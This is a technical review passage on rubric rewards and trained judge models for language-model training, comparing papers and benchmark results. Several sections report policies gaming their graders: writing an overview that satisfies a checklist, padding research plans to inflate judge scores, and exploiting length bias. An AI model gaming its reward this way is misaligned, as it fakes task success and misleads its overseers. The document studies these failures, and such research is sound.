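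Both methods applied the same few rules to whole classes of prompts. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gave each of 130,000 instructions from real users its own checklist. Small models first wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then wrote a checklist of the ways such answers could fail and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model scored every answer on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 samples of each score to reduce noise. If the model was confident that code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, it also wrote a program to do so, and the program's result counted for half of that item's score.

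The researchers used these scores to rank pairs of answers, not directly as rewards. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the one with the higher weighted score was labeled "chosen". The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs without a separate reward model. The checklist therefore produced preference labels in the form that RLHF uses, with a model as the rater.

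A controlled comparison suggests that the checklist itself helps. When the same 72B judge gave 25 overall scores without a checklist, training lowered the policy's result on InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, from 78.1% to 76.1%. Training with checklists raised it from 78.1% to 84.1%. The comparison with reward models is closer than the paper's title suggests. The reward model ArmoRM reached 83.5% on InFoBench, and another, Skywork, beat the checklist by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation. But the checklist was the only method that improved the policy on all five tests, and both reward models made the policy worse at obeying exact constraints on form.

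In early runs, the policy also sometimes satisfied the checklist without serving its purpose, by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added one item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, for whether the response addresses the request directly and without irrelevant material.

### Turning a rubric into a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the rubric score itself as the reward in GRPO. Each prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$ and a function $c_j$ that equals 1 if the answer $\hat{y}$ meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. In what they call explicit aggregation, a judge decides each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

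$$r(x, \hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x, \hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. A language model writes the rubric and labels each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights for these labels at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They intend each Pitfall criterion to describe a likely mistake to avoid, so an answer earns the 0.9 by not making it.

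Suppose the ibuprofen question has one criterion of each kind, and the policy writes three answers:

- Answer A: "Do not give ibuprofen."
- Answer B: "Children who react to naproxen can also react to ibuprofen, so give 10 ml and watch for wheezing. Next time, ask a pharmacist about an alternative."
- Answer C: "Give 10 ml."

| Criterion | Label and weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent not to give ibuprofen | Essential, 1.0 | yes | no | no |
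| Explains the link between naproxen and ibuprofen | Important, 0.7 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests asking a pharmacist about an alternative | Optional, 0.3 | no | yes | no |
| Avoids suggesting aspirin instead | Pitfall, 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reward | | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 1.9/2.9 = 0.66 | 0.9/2.9 = 0.31 |

Answers A and B get the same reward, even though A is safe and B could put the child in hospital. In a GRPO group made up of A, B and two copies of C, both A and B get an advantage of +1. The update then reinforces the dangerous answer as strongly as the safe one.

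Under the instructions for the rubric writer, a response that lacks an essential point is invalid, but in a weighted sum other criteria can make up for the omission. The weights of an average rubric in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data add up to about 5.6, so a response that misses one essential point loses about 18% of the reward. A developer could instead set the reward to zero whenever a response fails an essential criterion. That would protect the child, but a hard prompt on which every response fails would then provide no learning signal.

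Gunjal and colleagues also tried implicit aggregation. The judge sees the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric with its labels, and rates the answer from 1 to 10. If $D$ stands for the rubric with its labels, and $J$ for the judge's rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

$$r = J(x, \hat{y}, D)$$

A judge with enough medical knowledge can give answer B a low score for its mistake, whatever else the answer gets right. But a fluent explanation can also inflate the score, and a developer who sees a score of 7 cannot tell which criteria produced it. With explicit aggregation, the developer can look up which criterion the answer failed.

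### Where the criteria come from

GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Each model received the question and a reference answer, with instructions to write 7 to 20 criteria. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, so they were usually close to the minimum.

The reference answer is meant to stand in for an expert, but a rubric can include many criteria that don't come from it. In a published example from the science data, the reference answer is one sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria comes from that sentence. The other six come from the question and from the rubric-writing model's criteria for a good answer. One requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", a misspelling of emulsifiers that the model copied from the question. The prompt for medical rubrics also invites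 criteria about style and empathy. The rubric writer's preferences can therefore affect the reward before the judge scores any answers.

The wording of pitfall criteria can conflict with the weight they are given in training. The published medical example concerns a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate, and its pitfall criterion reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Its weight is −1, so an answer that omits the warning correctly loses a point. In training, however, Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a weight of +0.9, on the understanding that the wording describes good behaviour. A judge that applied this criterion literally would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. That may be one reason why the policy scored 37.2% both with and without pitfalls in a later test. Gunjal and colleagues suggest another, that models are poor at predicting which mistakes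 a policy will make.

### The results on HealthBench

Their main test was HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 262 physicians across 60 countries took part, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). TechRound counts 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, each worth up to 10 points or a penalty. OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide which criteria an answer meets. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with one another. But such agreement did not predict which of Zhao and colleagues' judges would accept empty answers.

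Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps with 16 answers per prompt, using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini as the judge in both training and evaluation. Implicit aggregation beat a baseline in which the judge rated answers from 1 to 10 without guidance, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Rubrics written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of four general criteria, such as accuracy and conciseness. *RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that, in evaluation, physicians' question-specific rubrics consistently helped a judge pick the better of two answers.

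A second experiment allows a more detailed comparison. Gunjal and colleagues trained the policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

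All three rubric rows use implicit aggregation, which was also the best variant in the main experiment. So the paper's strongest results come from a judge that gives an overall score, as in direct rating, and the only difference is that it reads the checklist first.

Compared with direct rating, a rubric alone added 8.1 points, a reference answer alone added 7.8, and a rubric based on the reference added 12.0. The rubric used alone was written without an expert answer to draw on, so a list of things to look for evidently helps this judge even when the list contains no expert knowledge. Rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did nearly as well as those written by a 72-billion-parameter one, at 31.9% against 32.7%.

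The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points, though Gunjal and colleagues call the improvement significant. In another of their tables, a set-up that appears nearly the same as the one in the 35.9% row scored 37.2%, and this 1.3-point gap gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. The 1.1-point advantage of model-written rubrics over physicians' rubrics is therefore no evidence that models write better ones. Removing labels such as Essential and Important raised the score to 38.8%, the highest in the study, so the weighting had no visible benefit.

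The HealthBench scores may also overstate the improvement. If gpt-4o-mini consistently overrates some feature of an answer, the policy can learn that feature in training and earn credit for it again in the test, and later measurements showed that gpt-4o-mini is a weak judge. HealthBench is also a rubric test, so a policy trained with rubrics has practised covering the kind of points it counts. GPQA-Diamond avoids both problems because it has fixed answers, and the improvement there was real but much smaller.

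### Do rubric rewards contain RLVR?

Gunjal and colleagues state that RLVR is a special case of their method. If a rubric has a single criterion with weight 1, and its check $c_1$ tests whether the policy's answer matches the known one, the formula for explicit aggregation reduces to the reward used in RLVR.

The algebra is correct, but it does not specify how $c_1$ is computed. In RLVR, a program computes it by a fixed procedure. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, gpt-4o-mini's score replaces the correctness function. The same algebra would also cover RLHF. The paper allows criteria with continuous values, so a developer could use the single criterion "people would like this answer" and have a reward model supply its value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Because the formula includes both RLVR and RLHF as special cases, it cannot show that a rubric reward is as trustworthy as a program's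 check.

The remark also applies only to explicit aggregation. In the implicit version, which performed best, the judge gives a single mark out of ten instead of adding up separate verdicts. It would still give a mark out of ten if the rubric had only one criterion.

Elsewhere, Gunjal and colleagues describe rubrics better, as a middle ground between correctness checks and preference rankings. How close a rubric is to either depends on its criteria, and the formula adds factual criteria and matters of taste together.

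### Longer and harder rubrics

If a good answer and an excellent one both meet every criterion, they earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the difference. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to write rubrics that even strong answers would not fully satisfy. They produced about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following.

Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, were given each prompt with a sample answer and proposed criteria, which another model call merged. The merging model then examined two of the highest-scoring answers and added criteria for qualities the merged rubric had missed. Medical and writing prompts ended up with more than 30 criteria on average. Programs check items such as word counts, a judge decides the others, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, as in explicit aggregation.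 Li and colleagues note that other methods infer the criteria from preference labels, which brings human choices back in at the first step.

Better rubrics made a large difference. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical questions from Gunjal and colleagues. The model scored 47.7% on HealthBench when trained with the original rubrics and 62.1% with rubrics from Li and colleagues' procedure. GPT-4o had written the original rubrics, so part of the improvement must come from using newer models. In a separate test on Li and colleagues' own data, training with rubrics from a simple request to GPT-5.1 led to a score of 60.9%, compared with 66.2% for the full procedure.

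Their best medical policy scored 69.3%, above the 67.2% reported for GPT-5. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate about 30,000 answers by GPT-5.1, each the best of six by rubric score. Reinforcement learning alone reached 66.2%, so imitation explains only a little of the result. The policy also beat GPT-5 on a second medical test, LLMEval-Med, by 83.2% to 80.0%. But a policy trained in the same way on science rubrics scored 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7%. Given that gap, the medical policy, which has 14 billion parameters, has probably become very good at including what medical rubrics list rather than overtaken GPT-5 in medical knowledge. That skill is narrower than the score suggests, though it is still useful to a patient who needs a complete answer.

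Rubrics helped least in creative writing. On a creative-writing test, the 14B policy scored 62.9% with reinforcement learning alone, 66.9% with imitation alone, and 70.4% with both. The maker's own trained version of the model scored 64.6%.

The policy's HealthBench score also rose with the size of the judge, from 60.3% with a 7-billion-parameter judge to 62.3% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 66.2% with the 120-billion-parameter judge that Li and colleagues adopted. On 940 criteria, the kappa for agreement with people was 0.58 for the 7B judge and between 0.74 and 0.80 for the larger judges. The 30B judge thus agreed with people almost as well as the largest ones but produced a noticeably worse policy. Adding criteria with negative weights lowered the score from 66.2% to 63.2%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria.

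### How reliable the verdicts are

A rubric cannot help if the judge applies its criteria wrongly. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) present a software framework for grading with rubrics and use it to measure such errors. The framework puts each criterion to the judge in a separate request, because a judge that considers several at once tends to let its verdict on one affect its verdicts on the others. They write that rubrics "structure evaluation but do not eliminate these failures", where the failures are inconsistency, bias and guessing under uncertainty.

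On student answers to university chemistry questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on 78.0% of 819 verdicts. Showing it five graded examples raised this to 80.7%. A much older and smaller model trained specifically for the task had reached 86.8%. Yes-or-no criteria about chemistry are close to the best case for a rubric, yet about one in five of Gemini's verdicts differed from the human grader's. At that rate, a rubric with ten such criteria would produce about two differing verdicts per answer.

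Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also graded research reports on 931 criteria written by AI researchers. They agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 14 to 15% of criteria about listing items or giving depth, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. Gemini gave much higher scores overall. Its average for OpenAI's research system was 0.771, compared with 0.620 from Claude. Under GRPO, generous scoring does harm only if it favours one kind of answer.

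Length is a likely example. In 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash identified 70% of the answers that the reference labels marked as too brief, but only 14% of those marked as too long. The sample is small and covers one judge. But training a policy with such a judge encourages longer answers, because each added sentence may satisfy another criterion and excess length is rarely penalised.

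### Research plans that experts preferred

The best evidence that rubric rewards can produce answers people find better comes from research planning. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to plan a study from a stated goal. Trying out every plan would be too slow, so they drew the reward from published papers. For each paper, one model extracted a research goal, a reference plan and a list of requirements for a good plan. Another model selected the best examples and cut each list to ten items. The machine-learning part of the training set came from 6,872 papers.

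The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was a fixed copy of the same model. The judge was therefore no more capable than the policy was at the start, but it could see the rubric and the reference plan. For each rubric item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke, such as by being vague or needlessly costly. The item counted as met only if the list was empty. In trials with a smaller policy, the policy trained with both the rubric and the guidelines met 29.7% of rubric items, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 20.9% with the guidelines alone, 19.8% with the rubric alone and 12.0% before training.

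In early runs the plans grew much longer. Goel and colleagues expected this, since a longer plan covers more items and language-model judges tend to give longer answers higher scores. They didn't limit the length of the policy's reasoning, but they subtracted 1 from the reward, enough to cancel a perfect score, if the final plan exceeded 750 words.

After training, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and the original model for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison:

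| Question | Share favouring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the stated requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Tests its hypotheses more soundly | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed on an overall winner, the trained model won 31 times and lost twice. The experts also considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. These results are stronger evidence than HealthBench scores because the experts took no part in the reward. However, the experts judged plans that nobody had carried out, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, and did not compare the rubric-trained model with one trained on another reward.

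The trained model's plans included more of what the rubric required, but they also became more complicated and somewhat harder to follow. Goel and colleagues trace the added complexity to the judge. The training judge's marks for cost and effort improved during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a reference judge not used in training, got worse. The two judges' overall rubric scores began to diverge after about step 120. The training judge's scores kept rising, and later plans contained superfluous detail that may have inflated them. Goel and colleagues recognised this as the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues had measured, and used the checkpoint from step 100 for their main results.

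They could use a stronger model to detect the problem. A company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use and would need experts for this work, as Goel and colleagues point out. Even a stronger model would not fully replace experts. The majority verdict of three frontier models agreed with the experts' consensus with a kappa of only 0.297, so such panels can detect a trend over many plans but are unreliable for any single plan.

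### Gains that a random reward can produce

Several of these studies used models from the Qwen2.5 family, which improve under some rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The same training often produced no improvement in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

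Their explanation concerns clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so only the lower limit of 0.72 affects it. Once random updates have pushed the token below 0.72, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases. A rare token can hit both limits. On balance, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code without running it, and answers that do this are more often correct. Under spurious rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65% to more than 90%.

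Other researchers dispute how much clipping explains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains to test answers that the model had memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) acknowledges that Qwen2.5-Math may have seen such answers, but studies the effect with training data that its authors believe was new to the model. It finds that clipping under random rewards mainly makes the model's choices more certain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) puts more weight on the starting model and the prompt. It reports that two versions of a model changed by different amounts even when trained on identical answers with identical random rewards. Some of the gain may also reflect a poor starting measurement, since *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu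 argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training.

*Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), includes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Gunjal and colleagues trained. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, the model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. The model probably learned to present answers in the form that the checker reads, since it could hardly have learned that much mathematics from such rewards. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, so random rewards do not help in every set-up.

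A large gain over an untrained Qwen2.5 model is therefore poor evidence that the reward was any good. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison with direct rating is more reliable, because both policies started from the same model and were trained with the same algorithm. Any effect GRPO has regardless of the reward should have helped both, so it cannot easily explain why one scored 23.9% and the other 35.9%. Their fixed list of general criteria is also a useful control, though a stricter one would score each answer with a rubric written for a different question. If that produced a similar gain, the content of the rubrics would matter little.

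Goel and colleagues also repeated the training on other model families. The scores for research plans rose from 12.0 to 16.7 with Google's Gemma 3 4B and from 4.9 to 18.5 with Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from rubric rewards therefore don't depend on the peculiarities of Qwen models, at least for this task and with language models as the judges.

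## Generative reward models: training a judge on preference labels

The judges that applied rubrics in those experiments were mostly general-purpose language models following instructions. Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, usually on the preference labels of RLHF. The result is called a generative reward model because it writes its verdict, often after some written reasoning. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), also uses the term for untrained judges, since their scores have to be extracted from text too. For trained judges, the training data determine what counts as a correct verdict.

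### From a score to a written verdict

The reward model of RLHF outputs a single number and no longer writes. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, kept the ability to write. They wanted to pick out correct solutions to mathematics problems. The usual tool was a classifier that computes a number $z$ for a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

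$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Their judge reads the problem, the solution and a question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of one word:

$$r(x, y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Training makes "Yes" more probable after correct solutions and "No" more probable after wrong ones. So far the change is small, since both models read the solution once and give one number. But a model that can write "Yes" can also write out a check of the solution first. Each check is a random sample, so one may find an error that another misses. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample $K$ checks $v_1, \dots, v_K$ (usually 32) and average the scores:

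$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

In one example, a man replaces cable television with three streaming services, two of which cost $10 each with a 20% discount for taking both. The solution wrongly charges him $8 for the two instead of $16. The classifier scored this solution 0.999, while the judge that wrote out its checks scored it 0.0015. The judge did less well on another solution, which contains an algebra error. Its average score was 0.438, so many of its 32 checks must have missed the error. The classifier scored that solution 0.827.

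Zhang and colleagues used a 9-billion-parameter judge to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions to GSM8K problems, which raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. The judge's training labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so they did not depend on anyone's preferences.

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, applied the same idea to preferences. Their judge sees two answers and writes which is better, and its training data say which answer won. The probability $p$ of a written verdict can replace the score of an ordinary reward model, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the difference in reward between an answer and some fixed comparison answer is

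$$r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A judge that prefers the new answer with probability 0.73 gives it a reward about 1 higher than the answer it is compared with. The judge's written judgment can replace a conventional reward model's score in the training loop.

To teach the judge to reason, Mahan and colleagues had it write reasons and a verdict for each pair, then checked the verdict against the label. Training only on the reasoning that reached the labelled verdict did not improve agreement with held-out labels, which was 67.4%, compared with 67.75% for the untrained judge. When training also contrasted this reasoning with reasoning that reached the wrong verdict, agreement rose to 73.9%, about the same as for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

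Mahan and colleagues report that the written judge beat the ordinary reward model by 10 to 45% on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Their untrained judge was already strong there, and training added only 2 to 6%, so most of the advantage seems to come from abilities the language model had before this training. The labels in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, a collection of pairs rated by a language model, so agreement with them is only indirect evidence of agreement with people.

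### Principles, critiques and votes

A judge that only compares pairs cannot score a single answer, and GRPO needs a score for every answer in a group. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that can score any number of answers. It reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes principles for judging them, which are in effect its own rubric. It then critiques each answer under those principles and gives each a score from 1 to 10.

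Training had two stages. First, an older DeepSeek model wrote principles, critiques and scores for each example three times. Liu and colleagues discarded attempts whose scores contradicted the label, as well as examples on which all three attempts were right, which they considered too easy. The judge learned to imitate the remaining attempts. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 examples. The judge earned 1 if it gave the highest score to the answer with the best label, and −1 otherwise, including when that answer tied for the highest score. For single answers, which came only from problems with a known result, the judge had to give the exact label to earn 1. The KL penalty had twice the weight used in DeepSeekMath, because the judge collapsed on some kinds of test when the penalty was weaker.

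The judge can repeat the whole process several times and add up each answer's scores. Two answers that both get a 7 in one round might total 53 and 58 after eight. An ordinary reward model gives the same number every time, so repetition adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model, which outputs only a number, to predict which of the judge's verdicts would match the labels, and they counted only the half it rated most likely to match.

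They tested the judges on sets of answers where a label names the best one. The figures are averages over four such tests:

| Judge (27 billion parameters) | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM without principles | 67.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one verdict | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes with the second reward model | 72.8% |

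The ordinary reward model, trained on compatible data, did better than DeepSeek-GRM at predicting human votes between chatbot answers (68.3% against 64.7% for a single written verdict) and at picking correct answers (66.7% against 59.8%). DeepSeek-GRM made up the difference in the averages mainly on questions about harmlessness, where the ordinary model did badly. Its breadth is an advantage in a judge meant for every subject, but writing reasons did not make it better on every kind of question. It is also slower, which Liu and colleagues say hinders its use in large-scale training. They left using it to train a policy for future work.

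### Three judges trained to reason

Three other projects from 2025 trained judges by reinforcement learning in much the same way. They differ mostly in where the labels came from.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built its preference labels without asking anyone to compare answers. For 17,000 requests from real chatbot users, a language model wrote a distorted version of the request and answered it, and that answer is labelled as the worse one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer is one with the wrong result. The judge earns a reward of 1 for naming the better answer and 0 otherwise. In one variant, it must name the better answer in both orders to earn the 1, because judges often favour an answer for its position. Even the largest version, with 70 billion parameters, changed its verdict or tied in about a fifth of cases when the order was reversed.

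Another variant of J1 scores one answer at a time, although its training labels only record which of two answers is better. The judge scores the two answers separately and earns a reward of 1 if the better one gets the higher score. This eliminates position bias, because the answers are not presented in any order. On a test of picking correct answers, the 8-billion-parameter version was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the version that compared pairs and had to be right in both orders.

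*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that first sorts each request into "chat" or "reasoning". The judge solves reasoning problems itself and compares the answers with its solution, while for chat requests it writes a weighted rubric, explains the weights and applies the rubric. It was first trained to imitate about 8,700 examples in which OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told which answer had won and explained why. In reinforcement learning, it then received a reward of 1 for matching the preference label and −1 for missing it. The best RM-R1 judge, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% over three tests, compared with 78.8% for the best ordinary reward model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters.

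The paper calls reinforcement learning alone insufficient, but in its own breakdown of results on one test, RewardBench, that step produced most of the improvement. The untrained model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 89.5%, written rubrics to 90.1%, sorting the requests to 90.8%, and the imitation stage to 91.4%.

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge on GPT-4's scores, using a reward with several parts. Suppose GPT-4 gave two answers 8 and 5, and the judge gives them 9 and 5. The judge earns 1 for the correct format, 2 for the right order, 0.6 because its scores are off by no more than 2 in total, and 0.2 because the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's, for a total of 3.8 out of a possible 4.2. If it had given them 5 and 8, it would have earned −0.5. On a test with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 score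 (a measure that combines missed and false verdicts) of 75.05, compared with 72.48 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1 and 67.98 for the same model trained by imitation.

### A preference label as the answer key

All these judges are trained by RLVR. The judge is the policy, and a short program checks its verdict against a stored label, as it would check the answer to a mathematics problem. In its task definition, RM-R1 calls this the "ground truth label that indicates the preferred response". The check is as mechanical as in mathematics, but for most of the chat data the label records a preference.

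The simplest case is a judge that scores answers from 0 to 9. Let $s$ be its score and $\ell$ the rater's. A natural reward is

$$1 - \frac{(s - \ell)^2}{81}$$

where 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the label is 8 and the judge predicts 5, the reward is $1 - 9/81 = 0.889$. Anyone can recompute that number, and nobody can dispute it without disputing the label.

Now suppose the 8 came from a rater who liked the well-explained answer about ibuprofen that ended by recommending 10 ml. A judge that detects the danger and writes 1 receives a reward of $1 - 49/81 = 0.395$. A judge that repeats the rater's mistake and writes 8 receives a reward of 1. Training therefore pushes the first judge towards the rater's mistake, because the program checks only whether the judge agrees with the rater, not whether the answer was good.

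The form of the reward also determines how a judge learns to score answers on which raters disagree. A squared-error reward trains it to predict the average rating. If 60% of raters would give an answer 8 and the others 3, the judge earns the most by scoring it 6, which no rater would give. A score of 6 earns 0.926 on average, while a score of 8 earns 0.877.

Reinforcement learning that rewards a judge for matching raters' choices favours a judge that always names the majority's choice, though a KL penalty restrains this. If 60% of raters prefer answer $A$, and a match scores 1 and a miss −1, a judge that always names $A$ receives an average reward of 0.2, while one that names $A$ 60% of the time receives only 0.04. An ordinary reward model trained on the same choices would assign $A$ a probability of 0.6, which records the raters' disagreement. A judge trained to match labels may lose that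 information. *Think-RM* (2025) describes a partial remedy, a judge whose verdicts run from −3 to 3 to express both the direction and the strength of a preference. The scale helps only if the raters recorded that strength.

### Criteria chosen to reproduce preferences

Developers can select a rubric's criteria by whether they lead a judge to verdicts that match the preference labels. The rubric may still look more objective than a verdict, because its criteria can mention facts. Liu and colleagues selected criteria this way in a preliminary experiment. GPT-4o wrote principles for judging pairs of answers, and the researchers kept those that led to the labelled verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult chat questions was 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its unfiltered principles and 77.8% with the filtered ones. The researchers appear to have filtered on the same questions they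 tested on, so part of the gain from filtering may come from principles that gave the judge information about the labels.

DeepSeek-GRM's own principles are better evidence, because the model generated them without seeing the test labels. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 78.1%, so principles learned from preferences can evidently help another model predict preferences.

Other projects train the rubric writer. OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM train it to write criteria that reproduce preference labels, and C2 uses the same kind of data. A preference can then enter the reward before any judge reads the policy's answer. If raters preferred the full explanation that ended in a dangerous dose to the curt "Do not give ibuprofen", the rubric writer would be rewarded for listing "explains the link between the two drugs" and for leaving out the warning or giving it little weight. Every criterion might be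 factual, and a judge might apply each one without error. Checking the judge's accuracy would not reveal the raters' taste, because it would lie in the choice of criteria and their weights.

Such rubrics still have value because a developer can read the list, notice the missing warning and add it, which is hard to do with a reward model's single number. The rubric then no longer comes only from the labels, because it also includes outside medical knowledge.

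### What written reasons add

The most obvious benefit of a written critique is that people can inspect the judge's stated reasons. In an example from the RM-R1 paper, a judge comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms gave accuracy 40% of the weight and rejected one list partly on the grounds that "vision loss" was not typical of the disease. That reason is doubtful, since sickle cells can block blood vessels in the retina and damage sight. A doctor could catch this by reading the critique, but not from a bare score of 0.3. However, a reward for matching the preference label would be the same whether or not the reason was sound.

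The reasons a judge gives may also have little to do with how it reached its verdict. RM-R1 was first trained to imitate arguments from models that had been told which answer to defend. Liu and colleagues found that when they gave a model the winning answer as a hint, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a related problem in mathematics. Keeping only explanations that ended in the correct yes or no still left many poor ones, because a guess is right half the time. They therefore gave the model that wrote the explanations a correct solution to work from.

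Writing out its reasoning also makes a judge more accurate. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained the same model on the same data to give only verdicts, it averaged 77.4% over their three tests, compared with 81.2% for the version that reasoned. A version that first learned to imitate reasoning from o3 and Claude, and was then trained to give only verdicts, averaged 77.8%, so those examples can't explain the difference by themselves. The benefit ranged from half a point on RewardBench to 7.1 points on RMB, a test of helpfulness and harmlessness.

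Finally, a judge that writes critiques can use more computation on a hard case, either by reasoning for longer or by sampling several critiques and combining their votes. Voting reduces errors that vary from one sample to the next. But if all 32 critiques favour the longer answer because the raters did, the total will favour it too, and the agreement will make the result look more certain.

None of this gives the judge any source of truth beyond its labels and earlier training. Such a source can help a lot. When Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-GRM on pairs with one correct answer, it picked that answer 59.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and 60.4% with 32 votes. Given the reference answer, it reached 91.6%. On GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, the reference raised its accuracy from 55.6% to 99.8%, presumably because it only had to compare two answers with a known one.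 Su and colleagues' judge is always given the reference answer, and it does not need to write out its reasons.

A judge can still become better than its labels. JudgeLRM's smaller version, trained on GPT-4's scores, agreed with human raters more closely than GPT-4 did, with an F1 score of 72.12 compared with 61.80. The GPT-4 figure comes from an earlier paper, so the comparison is rough, but the result is plausible. If GPT-4's errors were partly random, training would average out the random part, and the new judge could also use what it had already learned. Consistent errors in the labels remain, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

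### How far checkable problems help

Defenders of these judges can reply that the training labels aren't all opinions. J1, RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM were also trained on mathematics problems with known answers, and RM-R1 on pairs of programs. A judge that has learned to check a calculation by redoing it has learned something about correctness, and it could apply the same habit to a medical answer.

The habit does carry over among subjects where answers can be checked. Zhang and colleagues trained their judge on school arithmetic and used it to choose among solutions to much harder competition problems. The share solved rose from 28% to 44.6%. In abstract algebra, the share rose from 37.9% to 53.5%.

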